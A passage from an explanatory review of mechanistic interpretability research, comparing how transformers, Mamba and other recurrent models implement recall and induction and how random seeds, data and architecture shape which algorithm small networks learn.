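Qwen2-0.5B used partly different circuits for English and Chinese on a task that differs between the two languages. To continue "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", English requires "walked", whereas a Chinese verb keeps its form. The model used some of the same heads to copy the verb in both languages. Disabling several late MLP layers reduced the share of English prompts with the right top prediction from 58 to 18 percent, but the Chinese share fell only from 25 to 24 percent. The comparison is not ideal because the Chinese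 share started low, but it suggests that the model adds an English-specific step to a partly shared circuit.

### What carries over best

Attention heads that match and copy tokens have carried over best. Researchers have confirmed their roles with interventions in models that differ in size, training data and language. Number representations based on the last digit and approximate size are also common, but researchers have causal evidence for them in far fewer models, and it is still unclear how models turn two numbers into their sum.

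Models differ much more in how many heads share a job, which layers those heads occupy, and which extra heads strengthen or weaken an answer.

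## How do state-space and recurrent models recall, compared with attention?

The mechanisms that carry over best between transformers all depend on attention heads that attend to earlier tokens. A recurrent model cannot do this, because it processes the text once and keeps only a state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. State-space models such as Mamba are modern recurrent models, and they also learn to recall facts from a text and continue repeated sequences. If they do this by the same steps as a transformer, those steps are not just a by-product of attention.

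### How a state carries information forward

In its simplest form, a state-space model updates its state *h* with each new input *x* and computes an output *y* from it:

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ + *Dx*ₜ

*A* controls how much of the old state is kept, *B* how the new input enters it, and *C* what the model reads out. *D* passes the current input directly to the output. In Mamba, *A*, *B* and *C* depend on the current token, so how much the state keeps can vary from token to token. A step size Δ, also computed from the token, sets *A* and the strength of *B*. In a typical case *A* is exp(−Δ). With Δ = 0.01 the state keeps 99 percent of its old content and takes in almost nothing new, while with Δ = 3 it keeps 5 percent and the new token largely replaces the rest.

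The influence of token *j* on a later output at *t* is therefore *C*ₜ*A*ₜ*A*ₜ₋₁…*A*ⱼ₊₁*B*ⱼ. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, arrange these products in a table with a row for each output and a column for each input. The table resembles a table of attention weights, with *C* in place of the query and *B* in place of the key, so researchers can draw "attention patterns" for models without attention.

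Each Mamba layer also applies a short convolution before the recurrence. It mixes the vector at each position with the vectors at the three previous positions, using weights that do not depend on the tokens. Information can therefore move between nearby tokens through the convolution and over longer distances through the state.

Linear attention is a related design. Ordinary attention passes its relevance scores through an exponential function, so it has to keep all the earlier keys and values. Linear attention replaces the exponential with a plain product of transformed queries and keys. The model can then keep a fixed-size running total of key-times-value products and multiply it by the query.

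The saving can make recall less accurate. Suppose a model stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and the value 9 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The total is 3 × (1, 0) + 9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8.4, 7.2). Reading it with the query (1, 0) gives 8.4 instead of 3, because the two keys overlap. Ordinary attention can avoid this by scaling up its scores before taking exponentials. Multiplying them by 20 gives 3.002.

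### What a fixed-size state cannot hold

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a fixed-size state limits how much a model can recall, however many weights the model has. Their task was to copy a random string. A model with 10 bits of state can be in only 1,024 different states when the string ends, so it can produce at most 1,024 different copies. That is less than 6 percent of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings. To copy random strings reliably, a model needs a state that grows in proportion to the string's length.

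A transformer stores more keys and values as the text gets longer. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that finds the earlier occurrence of the last *n* tokens and copies the token that followed, much like an induction head that matches several tokens at once. It fails only if a sequence of *n* tokens occurs twice, and the chance of that is below 1 percent for 300 random letters and *n* = 5. A transformer they trained seemed to work this way, since its accuracy held up when they planted repeats of up to four tokens and fell when the repeats were longer.

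A second experiment isolates the effect of not specifying in advance what the model must remember. The model had to find a short sequence in a longer text and output what came after it. Mamba and an LSTM did badly on texts longer than those in training when the short sequence came after the text, but they handled longer texts well when it came before, because they could then check for the match and ignore everything else.

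Jelassi and colleagues also found this difference in pretrained models. They gave Pythia transformers and Mamba models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model tested (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion), although Mamba models predict ordinary text slightly better than Pythia models of the same size.

The proof matters less for short texts than these results may suggest. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and note that the large Mamba models had enough memory for the texts they failed to copy. So a shortage of memory can't explain all of the gap, and how a recurrent model recalls a list that fits in its memory is a separate question.

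### Where the key and its value meet

Associative recall is the standard small test. The model reads a list of keys, each followed by its value, and then one of the keys again. After

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

the answer is 3. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained two-layer models of seven designs on this task, with 32 pairs per list and a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. They then used interchange interventions to find out where each model joins a key to its value:

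1. Run the model on the original list and save its activations between the two layers.
2. Replace the first C with another key, which should make the answer impossible to find.
3. Run the damaged list again, but restore the saved activation at one position, and check whether the probability of 3 recovers.

If restoring the position of the value 3 is enough to recover the answer, the first layer has already recorded there that the preceding key was C, as in the usual induction circuit. If restoring the final C is enough, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. If restoring the first C is enough, the first layer has not moved any information between positions, and the second layer performs the whole recall.

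The table gives the probability of the right answer, in percent, for models with vectors of 256 numbers. Picking one of the 32 listed values at random would score about 3%.

| Model | Intact | Key damaged | Key restored | Value restored | Query restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
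| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention and behaves exactly like the transformer here. Mamba and DeltaNet come fairly close in accuracy, but they have the answer at the last position after one layer. DeltaNet is a linear-attention model that corrects what it has stored under a key before writing to it again. Hyena, which relies on long convolutions, also has the answer at the last position after one layer, but with less success. H3, an earlier state-space model, and the purely convolutional BaseConv both fail.

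Arora and colleagues confirmed this contrast by training models with a single layer. Mamba's accuracy was 96.25 percent with one layer and 91.25 percent with two, whereas attention and Based could no longer do the task with only one. One Mamba model, with vectors of 32 numbers, performed retrieval in its second layer, so the layer can vary even within an architecture.

### Inside a single Mamba layer

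The intervention covered only what passes between layers, so the two algorithms these results seem to show may be the same one. A Mamba layer contains both a convolution and a recurrence, and could carry out two steps before passing anything to the next layer.

Arora and colleagues therefore restored activations inside the layer, just after the convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to a meaningful degree, the information about the key appeared at the next key, which is F in the example. The convolution's window at F covers 2, C, 3 and F, so it can put C and 3 into one vector. The recurrence then stores this vector, and the model retrieves the 3 at the final C. The remaining model moved the information about the key to its value, as attention does, but in the second layer.

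Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does perform induction after all, with the convolution associating key and value and the recurrence retrieving the answer. This is broadly right, since both kinds of model first join the pair and later look it up by its key. Whether they join it at the value or one token later is a difference in layout. But the steps themselves also differ, because attention keeps each pair separate until the query arrives and then compares the query with all of them, whereas Mamba has already combined the pairs into one state.

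Arora and colleagues tested whether the convolution is necessary by shortening its window from four tokens to three, two and one, and by removing it. Mamba learned the task with a window of two or more tokens, but failed with a window of one or no convolution. Based also failed when a long convolution replaced its short one.

At F, a window of two covers only 3 and F, not C. Models with this window still retrieved the answer in the first layer, so they presumably joined C and 3 at the position of the 3. Mamba can therefore work without the extra step to the next key, even though training usually leads to it.

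### Pairs that are not next to each other

Related words in natural text are often some distance apart, so Arora and colleagues designed a second task, associative treecall, in which a random grammar generates strings with a tree structure. Each rule of the grammar produces a group of symbols, and the last symbol in the group is the "parent" of the others. The model receives the string and one symbol from it, and has to name that symbol's parent. Since the distance between a symbol and its parent varies, a rule such as "take the next token" doesn't work.

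Mamba matched or beat every other design on this task. The interventions divided the models much as before. Attention, Based and now BaseConv recorded the association at the value, while the other models retrieved in a single layer. But Mamba could also learn this task without its convolution, reaching 93.4 percent at the largest width, compared with 92.2 for Based. Restoring the value in these convolution-free models brought the answer back, which showed that they had learned the two-layer method that attention uses.

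This is good evidence that the architecture does not dictate the mechanism. A recurrence can associate in one layer and retrieve in the next, but Mamba seems to rely on the convolution when it has one. The scores should be read with some care, because the grammar makes certain pairs more common than others and a model can partly memorise them. When Arora and colleagues kept a fifth of the possible question-and-answer pairs out of training, the widest attention model was 95.6 percent accurate on familiar pairs and 68.1 percent accurate on new ones.

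### The off-by-one pattern in pretrained Mamba

Small models trained on lists might learn methods that language models don't need. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for an induction circuit in a Mamba language model with 130 million parameters. (This is a different team from the one that traced the GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects.) They gave the model random sequences of the form A B … A, and replaced the value of one part of the model at a time with the value it had on a sequence where B was a different token.

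Changing the state in layer 17, just before the second A, lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10. Layer 20 had an effect of 2 or less, and most other layers had almost none. To find the position at which the information enters the layer-17 state, Wang and colleagues patched the output of the convolution. Patching it at A or at B had no effect, but patching it one token after B lowered the logit by 9 to 17. Patching the convolution's input showed that both A and B matter, each at its own position, so the convolution combines them one token after B. They call this the off-by-one motif.

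This is the position Arora and colleagues found. In a list of pairs, A is the key, B is its value, and the token after B is the next key. (*Towards Universality* places the merging at B in one sentence, but its patching results clearly put it at the token after.) Because the two teams used different models, data and code, their agreement is fairly strong evidence that Mamba tends towards this layout. Neither team knows why. The convolution could already combine A and B at B, and Wang and colleagues say that Mamba could in theory write the information without waiting for the next token.

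Wang and colleagues also compared the features of Mamba with those of Pythia-160M, which was trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature most correlated with it over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for two Pythia models trained from different seeds and 0.81 for two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. By this measure, changing the architecture matters only slightly more than changing the seed. But the best matches were mostly simple features, such as those that respond to one particular token, and any competent language model probably needs these.

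### Indirect objects in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters. They tested it on sentences with three names. In one, the friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, and the model has to name the recipient, Lucas. The model was right about 96 percent of the time.

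Several tests suggested that layer 39 was important for the task. In one, the researchers stopped every layer from passing useful information between tokens, then restored this ability one layer at a time, choosing the layer that helped most at each step, until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Layers 39 and 15 were needed in every variant of the task, and layer 39 was always restored first.

The convolution in layer 39 moves each name one position forward before the recurrence stores it. To check this, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the parts of the convolution separately and found that the part that mattered reads the previous token, at the position just after the name. When they subtracted the average vector for one name there and added the average for another, the model preferred the new name more than 95 percent of the time. Layer 39 writes its result only at the last token of the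 sentence. Wang and colleagues saw the same one-token delay for names in their smaller Mamba.

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* presents this shift as Mamba's own method for the task, but moving every name forward by one token doesn't determine which name to choose. The model must also detect that "Lauren" and "Isaac" occur twice. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that this happens before layer 39. The vectors for the first three names were interchangeable, but those for the two repeated names were not, and the convolution's window is too short to detect a repetition. GPT-2 also detects the repetition before it copies a name. Until someone traces the earlier layers, we can't tell whether Mamba detects it in the same way or how it uses the result.

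### Gathering and aggregating

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) examined how the largest models in this comparison, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The model has to give the letter of the right option, so it needs to find that letter in the prompt as well as know the answer.

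In the transformer Llama 3.1 8B, two attention heads do most of the recall. A gather head collects each option's content, including its letter, at the line break that ends the option. In the next layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to the four line breaks and takes information mainly from the one after the correct option.

Bick and colleagues showed how much the model depends on these heads by cutting it down to its first 18 layers and keeping only one head in each of the last two. The reduced model still scored 66 percent on MMLU, but only 39 percent on tests of general knowledge. Removing either head lowered its MMLU score to about 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. The full model is less sensitive to losing a head. When asked to recall one of 20 listed pairs, it was right 85.6 percent of the time with both heads, 76 percent without the gather head, and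 62 percent without the aggregate head.

They then looked for the same two steps in two recurrent models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. Using the attention-like tables, they blocked all but the expected connections, so gather heads could read only within an option and aggregate heads could read only the line breaks. Accuracy did not drop in any of the three models, so these connections are sufficient for the task.

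Llamba was trained to imitate a teacher model, Llama 3.1 8B, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same layers as the teacher's, so the resemblance could come from that training. Falcon-Mamba is the more important case because it had no such teacher and still developed both steps, in layers 35 and 36 of 64.

The recurrent models carry out the steps less precisely. Their aggregate heads also pick up tokens near the line breaks, and the models need more of these heads to compensate. In the reduced models, one aggregate head was enough for 98 percent of Llama's MMLU score, while Llamba needed two to reach 95 percent and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86 percent. Disabling 20 retrieval heads in the full models lowered Llama's score from 68.1 to 38.1, but Llamba's only from 60.7 to 59.0.

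When a model has both kinds of layer, the attention layers perform the second step. Zamba2-7B has about six Mamba layers for every attention layer. When Bick and colleagues stopped nine of its attention heads from reading the context at the last token, its MMLU score dropped from 64.3 to 34.9 percent, but its scores on the knowledge tests did not fall. They also built a version of Llamba by training each layer separately to imitate Llama. This version scored 33 percent. Putting back one attention head in layer 17 raised its score to 44 percent, and putting back a second raised it to 50.

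Bick and colleagues say their results conflict with those of Arora and colleagues, who by their account found different mechanisms in the two architectures. They attribute the conflict to the use of shallow models and artificial tasks. The later finding that Mamba's convolution associates tokens resolves much of the conflict, and the distance between tokens may explain the rest. A convolution can join neighbouring tokens within one layer, but an answer option is often longer than four tokens, so the model has to gather it through the recurrence and retrieve it in a later layer. The Mamba models without convolutions did something similar on the tree task. This explanation is incomplete, because Mamba models with a convolution still retrieved in one layer on that task.

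### What a model can represent and what training finds

A failed training run does not prove that an architecture is incapable of a task. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained over 3,000 models to distinguish training failures from limits of the architecture, mostly on a version of associative recall with several queries per list. Attention did well over a wide range of learning rates (the size of each training step). Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most learning rates but nearly perfectly in a narrow range, which an earlier study's coarser search could miss.

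Depth and width also affected accuracy. On a copying task, a 24-layer Mamba with 150 million parameters was right 16 percent of the time, while a wider 12-layer Mamba with the same number of parameters was always right. Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can express. Their results support this for lists that fit in the state, but it cannot be true for longer lists, because changing the learning rate does not remove the limit that Jelassi and colleagues proved.

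Some of the failures on associative recall may therefore be failures of training. Arora and colleagues varied the learning rate, but they trained only about 200 models per experiment, covering seven designs and five widths. That allows roughly six learning rates for each combination of design and width, spread over a thousandfold range. DeltaNet's uneven scores look like a result of this coarse search. It scored 85.3 percent with vectors of 64 numbers, 55.5 percent with 128 and 84.8 percent with 256. Hyena's low score may be due more to its size, since Okpekpe and Orvieto got a one-layer Hyena to solve lists of 256 tokens once its vectors had 1,024 numbers.

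The two studies contradict each other most directly on Mamba's convolution. Arora and colleagues found that Mamba could not learn associative recall without it. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a one-layer Mamba scored 98 percent without it and 99 percent with it. They used several queries per list, let the same tokens serve as keys and values, trained for 50 passes through the data instead of 16, and searched more finely for a learning rate. Any of these changes could explain the different results. Their result shows that Mamba can represent a solution without the convolution, so the earlier failure is evidence about which solutions training finds.

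In the same experiments, adding a convolution to a one-layer transformer raised its accuracy from 2 to 99 percent. Applying the convolution only to the keys was enough, which fits the induction account because the key at the position of the 3 then contains the C before it. Applying it only to the values worked equally well. This is harder to explain if the convolution uses no later tokens, because there would be no obvious way to match the final C to the right position.

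How Mamba recalls values without its convolution is also unknown. Even a single layer with only the recurrence and an MLP scored 98 percent. This model has no convolution to join the key to its value and no second layer for the attention-like method, so the recurrence probably joins them as it updates the state. Okpekpe and Orvieto measured accuracy and loss but did not intervene on the activations, so they did not trace this mechanism.

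## How much does the random starting point decide?

When two networks differ in architecture, data and seed, it is hard to tell which difference led to different circuits. Training one architecture on the same data many times, changing only the seed, shows the effect of the seed alone. In the small networks described so far, the seed mostly determines which version of one algorithm family a network learns, such as which frequencies it uses for modular addition. On some tasks, most clearly sorting, different seeds can also lead to algorithms that compute different intermediate quantities.

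### Two ways to sort a list

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers. Each network received the numbers in random order and wrote them out from smallest to largest, so at each step it had to find the next larger number in the list. Each layer had one attention head, and the input carried no information about position. All runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

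All the networks learned to sort perfectly. When Gatmiry and colleagues disabled the attention in the second layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, others got almost no list right, and very few fell in between. Disabling the first layer's attention made every network fail. The researchers call the networks that don't need the second attention layer single-stage and the others two-stage.

Suppose the list contains 12, 15, 19 and 40, and the network has just written 12. A single-stage network seems to work like this:

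1. The first layer attends mostly to 15, but also to somewhat larger numbers such as 19.
2. The MLP layers pick 15 out of this mixture.

A two-stage network adds an intermediate quantity:

1. The first layer attends to a number a little above 12, which is usually 15 but may be 19.
2. The result serves as a rough upper limit for the next number.
3. The second layer searches between 12 and that limit, and attends to 15.

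In typical cases, the first layer of a two-stage network attends most to the right number about 86 percent of the time, and the second layer about 99.5 percent. To test for the upper limit, the researchers set the current number to 250 and forced the first layer to attend to other numbers they picked. The number the second layer attended to most was usually between 250 and the picked number. It rose with the picked number until it levelled off at about 300. This is good causal evidence for step 2. The explanation of how the MLP layers make the selection in a single-stage network is still a hypothesis.

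Two-stage networks also differ from one another. When the next number is only 1 larger, most of them can find it without the second attention layer, but a minority cannot. The seed therefore determines both the algorithm and the variant of it.

### Longer lists

The two-stage networks sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, but the single-stage networks did not. Gatmiry and colleagues trace the difference to the gaps between neighbouring numbers. If a list has *K* numbers drawn from 1 to *N*, the average gap is (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1). With *N* = 128, that is about 7.6 for 16 numbers and about 2 for 64. Single-stage networks fail on runs of consecutive numbers even in short lists, but random short lists so rarely contain such runs that accuracy at the training length doesn't reveal the weakness.

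When the same architecture was trained to find the smallest number in a list, single-stage networks handled long lists better than two-stage ones, because the two-stage networks failed when many values lay close to the minimum. The sorting result also depends on having one head per layer, since single-stage networks with two heads per layer sorted long lists too.

### Tipping the balance

The researchers could choose the algorithm by changing the initial scale, which sets the typical size of a layer's starting weights. They trained 100 seeds for each setting:

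| Scale of layer 1 | Scale of layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |

A plausible explanation is that larger weights produce larger adjustments early in training, so the layer that starts with larger weights develops first. If the first layer solves the task before the second has become useful, nothing pushes the second to contribute. In single-stage networks, the second layer almost never attends to the number the network is about to write, which fits this explanation.

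The 26 percent figure therefore doesn't hold for sorting in general, because the random draw matters only while other settings leave the two algorithms closely matched. Width has a similar effect. With numbers up to 256, every network with vectors of 32 numbers was two-stage, the odds were even at a width of about 60, and no network with vectors of 80 was two-stage. Four-layer networks with equal scales needed attention in two, three or all four layers, depending on the seed. With the scale of the last three layers halved, 14 of 50 networks relied on the first layer alone.

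### Two ways to track a shuffle

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) reports a similar split in language models. The models read a sequence of 100 permutations of three or five objects and had to give the combined result after each one. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, which had already been trained on ordinary text.

Some models learned what the researchers call the associative algorithm. It relies on associativity, which makes *abcd* equal to (*ab*)(*cd*). With eight permutations, it takes three rounds:

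1. Each position combines its permutation with the one before it, giving products of two.
2. Each position combines its product with the neighbouring one, giving products of four.
3. The last position combines two products of four and has the answer.

Every round doubles the stretch that a position covers, so 100 permutations take seven rounds.

Other models learned a parity-associative algorithm. They first work out whether the result is an even or an odd permutation, which requires only counting the odd permutations in the sequence. For five objects, this cuts the possible results from 120 to 60. They then find the rest of the answer with a doubling procedure like the one above.

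To tell the algorithms apart, Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored one layer's original activations from the start of the sequence up to a chosen position. In the associative models, recovering the original answer required restoring a much longer stretch in deeper layers, because information about the first permutation had already moved towards the end. The parity-associative models showed the same pattern, but in the middle layers the restoration often recovered everything about the answer except its parity, which had reached the last position by a separate route. Probes could read the parity from early layers in these models, but only from the last layer, or not at all, in the associative models. The researchers call these signs necessary but not sufficient, so the models may do something more complicated than either algorithm.

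Both algorithms fit the description "combine neighbouring results", but only the parity-associative one computes parity separately, and this difference affects behaviour. The associative models generally did better on sequences longer than those in training. The parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the full answer right.

Changing only the order of the training examples could switch a model from one algorithm to the other. How often this happened depended on the model:

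- GPT-2 models split about evenly, whether or not they had first learned from text.
- Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm after training on text, and towards the parity-associative one when they started from random weights.
- Model size made little difference.

A preliminary task could override these tendencies. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even if they were pretrained Pythia models. Models that started from random weights and first learned to continue artificial documents, in which certain permutations tended to occur together, always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on random sequences had no effect. Li, Guo and Andreas counted the models of each type by sorting them according to how their accuracy fell with sequence length early in training. They did not repeat the interventions on every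 model, so the proportions are less certain than the existence of the two types.

### How a neuron settles on one frequency

Sorting and state tracking show that the starting point can matter, but not how a small random difference becomes a fixed choice. For group multiplication, the proof by He and colleagues that each neuron settles on one representation also gives a mechanism, which is easiest to follow for modular addition. A neuron has one set of weights for each input and one for the output, and at the start each set contains a little of every frequency. If αₖ is the strength of frequency *k*, their equations reduce to

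dαₖ/d*t* = *c*(αₖ² − λαₖ)

once the waves in the three sets line up and have equal strengths. Here *c* is a positive constant, and λ has the same value for every frequency at any given moment. The squared term arises because training strengthens a frequency in one set of weights in proportion to the product of its strengths in the other two. The λ term keeps the total size of the weights fixed.

Dividing a frequency's growth rate by its current strength, αₖ, gives its relative growth rate, *c*(αₖ − λ). This rate is always highest for the strongest frequency, so its lead over the others keeps widening until they have almost vanished. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins.

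This result covers only groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter and only the trivial representation is its own conjugate. For modular addition, this means an odd modulus. The result also assumes that the waves start aligned. The broader theorem, that every neuron ends with one representation, requires neither the restriction on groups nor the initial alignment. It assumes the simplified network and small logits described earlier, weight vectors of fixed length, and infinitely small training steps.

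The theory also explains the frequencies of single neurons better than those of whole networks. Every frequency is equally likely to dominate a neuron, so the neurons of a very wide network should cover all frequencies evenly, and two such networks should look much the same whatever their seeds. But the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used only five of 56 frequencies, so something besides the competition within each neuron must have removed the rest.

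For other groups, representations with larger matrices start with an advantage, because more of the random starting weights fall into them. A study by He and colleagues found that neurons trained on S₄, the permutations of four cards, favoured larger representations. Chughtai and colleagues had found the opposite tendency in S₅, where networks never learned the largest representation. The two studies used different activation functions and training data, but the number of neurons may also matter. A single neuron can settle on a large representation, but a complete circuit needs many neurons, and according to Wu and colleagues, the S₅ networks had too few for the largest one.

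### Computing the destination before training

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, argue that the seed affects the final result much less than it affects the time needed to reach it. They trained 20 networks on the same 40 percent of the S₅ multiplication table. All of them fitted the training examples within 400 steps, but they took between 27,600 and 160,500 steps to reach 95 percent accuracy on the rest of the table.

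Their prediction concerns the subspace that the embeddings occupy, meaning the set of directions in which they vary. They compute it from the multiplication table alone:

1. Work out the subspace that belongs to each irreducible representation.
2. Keep only the sets of representations that can distinguish every element of the group. This rules out the sign representation by itself.
3. Take the complete subspace of each remaining set, and choose the smallest.

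For S₅ this leaves a tie between standard and standard-sign, the two representations with 4 × 4 matrices. Each takes up 16 of the 120 available dimensions.

All 20 networks converged on the standard subspace. At the end of training, the median network had 90.5 percent of its embedding (measured by squared size) in that subspace, compared with 13.3 percent for random weights. Interventions suggest that the subspace matters. Networks confined to it from the start reached 95 percent accuracy in a median of 150 steps. Pausing ordinary runs at step 5,000 and turning the embeddings towards the standard subspace made generalisation come 2.4 times sooner, compared with 1.1 times for an equally large turn towards a random subspace.

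Different starting weights could still reverse the outcome. When Jeong and colleagues raised the initial share in the standard-sign subspace from 13.3 to 15 percent, three of ten networks learned standard-sign. At 18 percent, all five networks did. Ordinary random seeds apparently don't move the share that far from the average, but the researchers do not know why networks learn standard by default.

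The claim that we can compute in advance where training will end needs some qualification. The theorem behind it identifies which subspaces respect the symmetry of the task, but it does not imply that training ends in the smallest one. In the 50-seed experiment by Chughtai and colleagues, many S₅ networks learned representations with 5 × 5 matrices. The new results do not rule this out, since eight of the 20 networks had only 33 to 57 percent of their embedding in the predicted subspace. All 20 runs also used the same split of the table into training and test examples. The method requires each group element to be a separate input symbol, so it does not extend to ordinary text. A subspace limits what information the neurons receive but does not determine how they combine it, so the prediction cannot settle whether the networks multiply matrices or use cosets.

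### Repeated training of language models

*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family of language models, giving ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. It compared the models' performance, internal representations and weights, but did not trace circuits. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes training across these runs as broadly stable, with a few outliers.

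Studies of single attention heads mostly suggest that the seed changes where in the network a mechanism is located. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models trained from several seeds. These heads tended to appear at about the same time, after roughly 1,000 steps or 2 billion tokens, but in different positions.

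*What Survives the Reset* (2026) shows that even identical starting weights in the attention and MLP layers don't fix the positions of induction heads. Three models with the same random starting layers but different embeddings, data order and tokenizers had no induction head in common among 144 possible positions. When the layers came from a model already trained on English, the induction heads ended up in nearly the same places in all three. The shared heads were exactly those of the earlier model, so later training can keep a layout that earlier training set.

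In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues made a broader comparison, with 50 runs for each of their smaller designs and five for each version of GPT-2 small. They matched each attention head to the head in the same layer of another run whose attention patterns over 100 prompts were most similar. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable.

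The size of this dip is hard to interpret because heads in the early and late layers also resemble other heads in their own model, which makes a close match easier to find there. Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream was more stable than the heads, which is consistent with the models computing similar quantities with different components. But they used different similarity scores for the two, and neither score shows whether the models use the same steps.

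A seed can also have a lasting effect that has little to do with any algorithm. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave random text to untrained transformers and found that each was strongly biased toward certain next tokens, which differed from seed to seed. Enough of this bias survives training to identify the seed a model came from.

Occasionally the random seed decides whether training succeeds. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained GPT-2 small eight times, changing only the starting weights and data order. Five runs reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. If a circuit differs in one of those three, the cause may be a failed run, so a fair comparison between seeds has to check first that the models perform equally well.

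## What do data, architecture and regularisation decide?

The training data, the architecture and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) can also affect which of two algorithms a network learns, as the random seed and the initial scale can. Some results on these three factors are theorems about simplified networks, and others are measurements on networks trained in the usual way.

### When data allow a shortcut

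A transformer can use an induction head to copy a token from earlier in a text. If the token always appears at a predictable position, the transformer can instead find it by position alone. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied which of the two methods a transformer learns in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*.

In their task, a special token called the trigger occurs twice, and the network has to repeat after the second trigger whatever followed the first. Random filler tokens come before the first trigger and again before the second. In training, both stretches of filler have the same length ℓ, which can vary between sequences. With ℓ = 3, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9. Two methods work:

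- Induction: attend to the token that comes right after an earlier trigger.
- Positional shortcut: from position *T*, attend to position (*T* + 1)/2, which is 5 when *T* = 9.

Induction and the shortcut are both always right on the training data. But suppose a test sequence has one filler token before the first trigger and five more before the second. The second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is now at position 3. Induction still copies the answer, while the shortcut copies a filler token from position 5.

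Kawata and colleagues analysed a one-layer model in which each position already contains a record of the preceding token, so one layer is enough for induction. All weights start at zero, and training consists of one large step for each of two weight matrices. After these steps, the attention weights contain both the positional method and induction. Each filler length creates its own link between two positions, but sequences of every length strengthen the same induction link. Varying the lengths therefore weakens each positional link without weakening the induction link.

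Their measure of diversity, the max-sum ratio, compares the strongest positional link with the total:

*R* = max(*q*ₗ/ℓ) / Σ(*q*ₗ/ℓ)

where *q*ₗ is the share of training sequences with filler length ℓ. With a single length, *R* is 1. With lengths from 3 to 8 in equal shares, it is 0.27, and with lengths from 20 to 25, it is 0.19, so longer sequences help even when the number of different lengths stays the same.

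The theorem gives two thresholds. If *R* is below the lower one, the trained model answers every test sequence correctly, and if *R* is above the upper one, it fails on some. Both thresholds shrink in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of different trigger tokens, because the induction signal is divided among the triggers. If the lengths start at 1 and are equally common, the number of lengths needed grows exponentially with *m*, but if they start at about *m*, it grows only in proportion to *m*.

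The proof does not cover longer training or deeper models, so Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer with MLPs and a standard optimiser. More varied lengths again improved its accuracy on uneven sequences, though the change was less sharp than in the simplified model.

### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

Diversity has a different effect when a network can store the sources of its data. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random processes in which the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. The researchers drew *K* chains before training and generated each training sequence from one of them, without indicating which one.

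Earlier work had found four kinds of behaviour in this setting:

| | Counting single states | Counting pairs of neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predict each state as often as it has occurred so far | Predict what has followed the current state so far |
| Memorising | Recognise the chain from its state frequencies, then use its stored table | Recognise the chain from its pairs, then use its stored table |

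A memorising network needs less of a sequence to predict well, but it fails on chains it has not met in training.

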